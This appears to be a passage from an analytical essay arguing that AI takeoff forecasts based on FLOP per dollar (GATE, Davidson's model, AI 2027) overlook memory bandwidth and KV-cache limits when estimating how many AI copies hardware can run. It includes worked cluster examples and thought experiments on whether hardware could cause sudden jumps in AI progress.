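Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation affects economic growth. It uses a chain similar to Davidson's and borrows his idea of a gap in effective compute between the first substantial automation and full automation. Hardware efficiency is measured in FLOP per year per dollar. A $30,000 H100 can do about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year. For each automated task, GATE then calculates

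digital workers = runtime compute assigned to the task / runtime compute one worker needs

Both quantities are in effective FLOP per unit of time. GATE lists high-speed links, cooling and electricity among the extra costs of a large cluster, but these equations have no term for memory bandwidth or link speed. The paper acknowledges that effective compute leaves out limits on how far developers can parallelize work.

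GATE models bottlenecks between labour tasks but not between the parts of a computer. It gives tasks an elasticity of substitution below one, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back total output. GATE's list of fundamental limits to computation includes Amdahl's law and the speed of light, but its equations represent such limits as a single ceiling on FLOP per dollar.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

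AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), counts chips in H100-equivalents, using the same arithmetic measure as the US export rules. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated roughly 21 million.

Dean's forecast covers memory in more detail than the others. He expects the supply of HBM and advanced packaging to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year, and notes that memory bandwidth limits reduce the processing power available for inference. When he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run, he switches to a unit of 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth, roughly that of an H100.

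His calculation uses a hypothetical 2027 chip with the arithmetic throughput of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 and 17.8 TB of memory. The AI model's 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB at 4 bits each. Another 11 TB can hold the caches of 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Reading all 16 TB once per token takes 22 milliseconds, so a thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each set of weights were split across ten chips that served only ten copies, the same thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

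Each of these extremes has a limit that bandwidth doesn't capture. With 440 copies per chip, the arithmetic for one step also takes 22 milliseconds, even if the chip does 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit arithmetic it would take 44 milliseconds, and each copy would run at half the speed. Counting only bandwidth can therefore overstate the number of copies too.

At 1,350 tokens per second, the chips have 3 microseconds for each of the model's 250 layers. In Erdil's model, a single exchange between H100s takes at least 6.8 microseconds. Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips are fast enough, and is relatively confident that communication would not change his results much. But even if each layer needed only one exchange, that exchange would have to take less than half of Erdil's minimum time.

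The AI Futures Model, which the group behind AI 2027 released in late 2025 and updated in 2026, has separate inputs for the compute used in training, in research experiments and in running AI coders, which makes it easier to use a different efficiency for each. But each input is a single quantity of compute, so converting compute into AI coders has the same weakness as in Davidson's model. The model takes hardware growth as given and does not simulate AI speeding up chip design.

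### From a cluster to a number of copies

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and wants to run copies of a model with 70 billion weights. At their 8-bit peak, the chips can do about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chips can generate 1.4 billion tokens per second. If each copy generates 44 tokens per second, that is enough for 32 million copies.

In the earlier memory-bound example, eight H100s served 50 users with 32,768 tokens of context each, also at 44 tokens per second. The cluster has 12,500 such groups of eight, so it can run 625,000 copies. The estimate based on arithmetic throughput is about 50 times too high.

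Two errors multiply to produce this gap. Counting two operations per weight leaves out attention, which adds about 60% to the arithmetic at this context length. The chips also spend most of their time waiting for memory, so they run at only about 3% of their peak arithmetic rate.

The next table shows how the number of copies depends on context length and KV cache precision. Every copy runs at 44 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, and the times exclude communication.

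| Context per copy (tokens) | Bits per number in the cache | Copies per eight H100s | Copies on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16 | 50 | 625,000 |
| 32,768 | 8 | 100 | 1.25 million |
| 32,768 | 4 | 200 | 2.5 million |
| 8,192 | 4 | 800 | 10 million |
| 2,048 | 4 | about 2,500 | 31 million |

Only the last row comes close to the estimate based on arithmetic. With a 16-bit cache, 32 million copies would have only about 640 tokens of context each, or roughly one page of text. That might be enough to sort short messages, but not to do a researcher's job. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 frees enough memory for only three more copies per group.

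Batching alone can't close the gap either, because 50 long contexts nearly fill the memory of a group of eight chips. Without batching, each group would run one copy, so the cluster would run only 12,500 copies instead of 625,000, although each would be faster. Copies that work from the same documents could share part of their caches, which would allow larger batches.

Running the copies more slowly widens the gap. At 10 tokens per second, the cluster could do enough arithmetic for 141 million copies, but its memory has room for only about 660,000 long contexts. If the company moved caches to other storage and let copies take turns, memory bandwidth would still limit the cluster to roughly 2.8 million copies at this speed.

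The estimate based on arithmetic is much more accurate if the copies mostly read. In the 50-user example, the idle arithmetic units could process about 40 input tokens for every output token. If the copies read that much and the software overlaps prefill and decode perfectly, the cluster processes over a billion tokens per second. The estimate would then be nearly right for tokens processed, but still off by a factor of about 50 for tokens written.

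How much this error affects a takeoff forecast depends on what limits AI research. Dean expects the leading company to spend only 6% of its compute on running AI researchers in 2027, because it would have plenty of them and too little compute for their experiments. Such a company could make up for a threefold overestimate by raising the share to 18%, but not for a 50-fold one, because even using all of its compute would let it run only about 17 times as many AI researchers.

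### When AI helps design chips

In Davidson's model, AI workers speed up research on hardware, and better hardware makes room for more AI workers. *GATE* describes the research step with an equation for the growth rate of hardware efficiency H:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (a factor that falls to zero as H approaches its physical limit)

The constant θ sets how productive research is, λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending, and φ sets whether progress gets harder or easier as H rises. Since H is measured in FLOP per dollar, the equation predicts how much more arithmetic a dollar will buy. The same research might improve memory bandwidth much less.

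Suppose AI compressed ten years of hardware progress into one. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's GPUs, 16-bit FLOP per dollar would rise 31-fold and bandwidth per dollar only about twofold. A model that divides FLOP by a fixed runtime requirement would predict 31 times as many AI copies per dollar, but if the copies were memory-bound, the increase would be closer to twofold.

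This is probably too pessimistic, because past growth in bandwidth per dollar partly reflects NVIDIA's prices and designs, and AI researchers could focus on whatever the chips lack most, as Dean expects them to. In his forecast, AI-aided design raises the average chip's arithmetic per unit of area in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%. He attributes most of that gain to new inference chips, and his hypothetical chip has twice the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic. The benefit to decode could therefore be large even though the gain in FLOP is small.

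Better designs still depend on manufacturing capacity. Dean expects his inference chip to cost about $400,000 to manufacture, most of it for HBM. At TrendForce's forecast average price of $3.70 per gigabit for 2027, 17.8 TB of HBM alone would cost about $527,000. GATE models supply problems by making chips more expensive when spending grows quickly, and the paper notes that a chip factory takes roughly two years to build. A memory shortage would therefore raise the cost of hardware in GATE but wouldn't change the mix of arithmetic and bandwidth.

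How much progress a new chip represents depends on the metric. NVIDIA's Rubin equals 4 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, 8.8 in 8-bit arithmetic and 5.7 in memory bandwidth. Dean had projected 6,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 50% more than NVIDIA now lists. He did not expect a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s until Rubin Ultra in 2027, but NVIDIA now lists it for the first Rubin chip, a year earlier.

### The defence from constant utilisation

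A modeller could reply that utilisation takes care of all this. If running copies uses a fixed share u of peak arithmetic, then

useful capacity = u × peak FLOP/s

A constant u lowers the number of copies but not its growth rate. In GATE, for example, a user could get the memory-bound number of copies by multiplying the minimum runtime requirement by 50.

This reply works for growth rates, but the size of u still affects dates. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, making up for a 50-fold shortfall takes a little over three years, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Davidson's median simulation. The same factor also can't be used for training, where utilisation is around 40%.

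The defence has some historical support. The chip stock's total arithmetic and total memory bandwidth have grown at about the same rate since 2022, so u would have stayed roughly constant for a fixed memory-bound workload.

But the ratio has changed over other periods. Across NVIDIA's GPUs from 2007 to 2025, machine balance rose by 32.5% a year, which would cut u for such a workload by about 25% a year. More recently the change went the other way. Li's estimates imply that the world's capacity to run agents rose almost 1.8-fold per unit of 8-bit arithmetic in the year to mid-2026. A model with a constant u would have left out this rise, which accounts for more than a third of the growth in capacity (on a logarithmic scale).

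The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth can differ even between two versions of the same product. Epoch AI lists 720 PFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic for a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and 1,080 for the GB300 version, but 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth for both. A forecaster who counts 4-bit FLOP would estimate that the newer rack can run 50% more copies of an AI model. If bandwidth were the limit, the newer rack would run no more copies than the older one, although its larger memory could hold longer contexts.

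Operators can also change u without buying different chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can provide very different capabilities depending on how operators deploy them, for example whether they separate prefill from decode. Smaller caches also raise u, while longer contexts lower it. GATE's software term is unlikely to capture these changes, because it is based on studies of how much training compute a given level of performance requires. Those studies would not detect a method that halves the chip time needed for decode but leaves training unchanged.

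Finally, average utilisation changes when companies change what they use their chips for. Dean assumes 35% utilisation in pretraining and 20% in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. He expects pretraining's share of training compute to fall from 60% in 2024 to 5% at the end of 2027. With both rates unchanged, average utilisation in training would fall from 29% to about 21%.

These effects partly offset one another, and other errors may have mattered more so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated annual growth in effective compute. This finding implies that their training forecasts were too slow, but it doesn't test how they converted compute into running copies.

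Modellers could fix that conversion without changing the other steps. Epoch AI's estimate of token supply already calculates prefill and decode times separately. Davidson's model and GATE could do the same for AI workers, using the lower of the worker counts that arithmetic and memory allow. They would then need forecasts of bandwidth per dollar, memory per dollar and the length of a typical worker's context, none of which can be derived from the price of a FLOP.

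## Does a smooth FLOP price trend show that the real constraint is smooth?

Arithmetic has become cheaper fairly steadily for decades. This is a reason to expect gradual AI improvement only if the hardware that actually limits AI improves as smoothly as FLOP per dollar does. In that case, hardware seems unlikely to cause a sudden jump, because the limiting component improves a little at a time.

### Who argues from steady hardware to gradual progress

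The closest statement comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). AI Impacts considers the possibility that researchers already have the right algorithm and lack only the hardware to run it. Accumulating that hardware "might traditionally be expected to lead to continuous progress", it writes, though it adds that some people argue the opposite. AI Impacts doubts a jump mainly on historical grounds, having verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

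The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a stronger claim about hardware but doesn't conclude that AI will develop slowly. Kurzweil (2006) describes "very smooth exponential trends" in the price-performance and bandwidth of information technology, and says he can predict the cost of computing several years ahead. But he opens *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by complaining that people wrongly expect the future to resemble the present.

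A sceptical blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that exponential growth need not lead to an explosion. It calls Moore's law "the best historical analogy we have" for the growth of machine intelligence, but this uses hardware as an analogy for AI progress, not as its cause.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is often cited for the gradual view because of his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. His main argument, which doesn't depend on hardware prices, is that developers will build slightly weaker systems before very powerful ones, and that the weaker systems will already have large effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

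Davidson's framework comes closest to building the idea into a model. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, effective compute used in training determines how capable an AI system is. Open Philanthropy explains that in this framework, developers reach AGI by scaling up and improving current methods, without a new paradigm. The framework therefore largely assumes gradual progress, and its results aren't independent evidence that progress will be gradual.

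None of these writers claims that steady hardware prices alone guarantee gradual AI progress. But one can put together an argument from what they say:

1. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys rises steadily.
2. The amount of useful AI work a dollar buys rises in step with it.
3. Hardware will therefore not cause a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### Does arithmetic get cheaper steadily?

An exponential curve fits the price of arithmetic reasonably well over a decade or more, but often not over a year or two. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

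A smooth trend can also give the wrong date. The *SingularityisNear Appendix*, from Kurzweil's 2005 book, predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, around 2023. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 for an H100, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits, some 250 times less. Closing that gap at 41% a year takes about 16 years. (Consumer graphics cards offer more arithmetic per dollar, so the gap is smaller for them.)

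The trend might also change once AI does the research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend Moore's law past the point where machines had a billion times a human's computing power. Kurzweil replied that such machines would be what kept Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets cause and effect backwards, because the speed of progress depends on how fast engineers think, so chips should improve faster if engineers think faster.

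Yudkowsky compares this with the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. In the same way, Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved while working at a constant speed. If computer speed doubles every 18 months of research and the researchers run on computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that takes 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this calculation literally, but he expects the real curve to bend upwards too.

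He also gives the obvious reply that anyone can count transistors, but nobody can measure how hard the next chip is to design. Both sides have a point, but faster research would accelerate hardware progress, which is different from a jump, at least until the acceleration becomes extreme.

### Does useful work rise in step with arithmetic?

Useful work per dollar equals FLOP per dollar multiplied by utilisation. If utilisation falls by a steady 25% a year, useful work per dollar grows more slowly than FLOP per dollar but just as smoothly. The case for smooth progress therefore fails only if utilisation can change abruptly.

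Many objections to counting FLOP therefore don't show that the real constraint is uneven. For example, Yudkowsky points out that splitting a processor into ten parts with limited bandwidth between them can never improve its performance and will often make it much worse. This is a good reason not to treat a million slow chips as equivalent to a few fast ones, but it doesn't show that the capacity of those chips will suddenly change.

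### The minimum of several exponentials

In the fixed-proportions formula, the scarcest of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links sets the rate of work. If each grows at a constant rate, each is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the rate of work follows the lowest line.

When the bottleneck changes, two of these lines cross. Both allow the same amount of work at that point, so output doesn't jump, but its growth rate drops suddenly, which puts a kink in the curve.

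For example, suppose a workload is compute-bound and has twice the memory bandwidth it needs. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's GPUs, arithmetic per dollar grows 40.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar grows 7.8%. After about 2.6 years, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck, and growth in useful work per dollar falls from 41% to 8% a year. Each year then brings as much progress as 11 weeks did before.

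If the inputs grow at constant rates, a kink of this kind can only slow growth, because once the slower-growing input becomes the bottleneck, it remains the bottleneck. If a chip alternates between calculating and moving data, as in Amdahl's law, growth slows gradually, without a kink.

Growth can speed up when buyers can choose between two technologies, because they choose whichever is better at the time. If a new type of memory starts out worse but improves faster, growth increases once it overtakes the old type. But output still doesn't jump, because the two types are equally good when buyers switch.

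A slowly improving bottleneck is therefore a reason to expect slower progress, not discontinuous progress. A jump needs something else. Either the scarce resource improves in a single step, or a new workload or algorithm suddenly changes how much of each resource the work requires. In both cases,

gain in output = the smaller of k and s

Here k is the factor by which the scarce resource improves, or by which the work's need for it falls. The output that the next-scarcest resource could support, divided by current output, is s.

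(The formula treats resources as divisible, which memory capacity isn't always. A model that is slightly too large for a server becomes usable on it as soon as a slightly larger memory arrives. Operators can usually avoid this threshold by adding a chip or storing the weights in fewer bits.)

### Tenfold bandwidth overnight

If the main memory of every H100 became ten times as fast overnight, while arithmetic, memory capacity and links stayed the same, FLOP per dollar wouldn't change.

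Pretraining hardly changes either. The large multiplication from Falcon-180B needs 0.31 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the time for its memory traffic falls from 0.07 to 0.007 milliseconds. The chip does both at once, so the change saves almost no time. Some smaller operations in training are memory-bound, but if they took 10% of the time, the whole run would be only 1.1 times as fast. The largest future runs would benefit more, because servers could work efficiently on smaller pieces of a batch.

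For serving, the gain depends on the workload. With 50 users at 32,768 tokens of context each, the memory time falls from 22.6 to 2.3 milliseconds. This is still longer than the arithmetic time, so decode becomes ten times as fast in theory. With Erdil's allowance for delays and imperfect bandwidth, the time per step falls from 34 to 7 milliseconds, about a fivefold gain. With 1,000 users and short contexts, the chips are already compute-bound, so decode gets no faster. Prefill doesn't get faster either.

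Ten times the bandwidth speeds up a single chain of thought less than it speeds up serving, because delays in the links between chips remain. In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and 96,000 tokens of context needs at least 4.6 milliseconds per token, using about 30 H100s. With ten times the bandwidth, the minimum falls to 1.8 milliseconds, using six chips. The chain then runs 2.6 times as fast and uses roughly a twelfth of the chip time.

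A 2.6-fold gain in top speed for a single user would be a bigger break from its trend than a tenfold gain in bandwidth. The bandwidth gain equals about 8 years of progress at the growth rate from the P100 to the B200, while the speed gain equals about 13 years at the rate from the V100 to the H100.

### A method that removes most cache reads

Suppose instead that researchers find an attention method that reads only a tenth of the KV cache for each new token, with no loss of quality. The chips stay the same, so the change again does not affect FLOP per dollar.

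Pretraining doesn't generate text token by token, so it has no cache to reread. The method might also save arithmetic, but not much. If Llama 3 70B trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for about 7% of the arithmetic. Removing nine tenths of that would make training at most about 7% faster.

For the 50 users with long contexts, memory traffic per step falls from 607 to 124 GB, so decode becomes 4.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than with tenfold bandwidth because the chips still have to read all the weights.

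Even at 96,000 tokens, a chain running alone runs only about 7% faster, because its cache takes up just 31 GB, compared with 140 GB of weights, and communication takes more time than reading. But if it shares chips with 49 others, it gains as much as they do.

The table gives the speed-up for each workload. It leaves out communication, except for the single chain.

| Workload | Ten times the memory bandwidth | 90% fewer cache reads |
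|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Almost none | At most about 7% |
| Decode, 50 users with 32,768 tokens each | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| Decode, 50 users with 512 tokens each | 6.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Decode, 1,000 users with 512 tokens each | None | None |
| One chain alone, 96,000 tokens | 2.6 times | 1.07 times |

The effect on serving is larger if the method also shrinks the stored cache tenfold. Eight H100s then have room for 500 long-context users instead of 50, at the same 44 tokens per second each. The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier example could run 6.25 million copies of the model instead of 625,000.

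This has partly happened already with grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's latent attention, and the FLOP price series recorded neither change.

### How quickly a step would spread

New hardware reaches users gradually, but this smooths progress less than one might expect, because the stock of chips is growing fast. Suppose the stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025, and a chip with ten times the bandwidth makes up 25%, 55%, 85% and then 100% of shipments in successive quarters. The average chip in the stock would have 1.5 times the old bandwidth after one quarter, 2.6 times after two and 5.5 times after a year, which is still a steep rise, though not an overnight one.

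Software can spread faster because it runs on chips that people already own. If a new attention method works only with models designed for it, developers have to train those models first, which delays the gain by months. AI Impacts argues that easy copying doesn't create discontinuities by itself. A new audio player can reach millions of computers quickly, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This is a good argument about ordinary improvements, but it doesn't apply to a method that cuts traffic tenfold in one step. AI Impacts accepts that copying can amplify a jump with another cause.

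Chip makers announce their plans more than a year ahead, so developers can prepare models that suit the new hardware, and buyers may postpone purchases until it arrives. This makes a step less surprising, but it may also make it sharper, because developers and buyers are all ready to use the new chips at once. Yudkowsky suggests that manufacturers can also smooth progress deliberately. In his example, Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the progress the industry expected from Moore's law, even if the difficulty of making that progress varied much more. He has no data to test this.

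Spending should smooth progress in what people pay for more than progress in technical measures. AI Impacts gives the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeeded, bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more value per dollar. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since their explosive power per unit of weight jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly jump.

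The same could happen with memory. If demand for bandwidth is high enough, suppliers can keep much of the gain from faster HBM by charging more for it, as TrendForce's price forecasts for 2027 suggest they might. But spending can't quickly increase the supply of HBM when factories take years to build. Spending also does little to offset a gain from a published algorithm, which costs almost nothing to copy.

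### Smooth hardware and sudden AI progress

Even if every hardware attribute improved smoothly, AI progress might not. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guesses that better software drove about half of AI progress in the five years to 2023. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can improve itself to make large gains on hardware it already has or can rent, because waiting years for new chips would be a poor investment. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, and notes that sceptics of one often point to the difficulty of building better chips fast enough.

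This weakens the argument from hardware prices but doesn't remove the hardware constraint. Better algorithms still have to run on chips, and researchers need chips to test them.

Continuous progress can also be very fast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson writes that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down. Governments or companies that need several years to respond may find little difference between a steep curve and a jump.

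### Rate, timing and smoothness

When work is memory-bound, FLOP per dollar can greatly overstate how fast the real constraint eases. At the growth rates for NVIDIA's GPUs, bandwidth per dollar would take about 45 years to improve as much as arithmetic per dollar does in ten. That comparison depends on NVIDIA's prices and on continued demand for the same mix of hardware. The world's total arithmetic capacity and total memory bandwidth, by contrast, have grown at similar rates since 2022. For pretraining, FLOP per dollar gives roughly the right rate.

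A forecast based on FLOP can get the growth rate right and still be years off on timing. With compute growing 3.4-fold a year, the 50-fold overestimate of AI copies described earlier makes such a forecast a little over three years too early. A tenfold saving from a new attention method, which the forecast would also miss, would bring the actual date forward by almost two years.

The case against the FLOP metric is weakest on smoothness. A slower-growing bottleneck produces no jumps, and the recorded steps in memory bandwidth are much smaller than ten years of earlier progress. Still, the price of a FLOP is poor evidence that the constraint is smooth, because it would stay the same in both thought experiments. It can also show a jump when the constraint has barely changed. Tensor cores raised peak 16-bit arithmetic about sixfold from the P100 to the V100, but memory bandwidth rose only 1.2-fold,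 so memory-bound work gained very little.

Jumps are most likely in work that depends heavily on one scarce resource, such as serving long contexts. They are least likely in pretraining, where arithmetic is the main limit and developers already spend heavily to get more of it. A forecaster trying to predict a jump in serving capacity would have to track memory bandwidth, KV cache size and context length, as well as the price of arithmetic.
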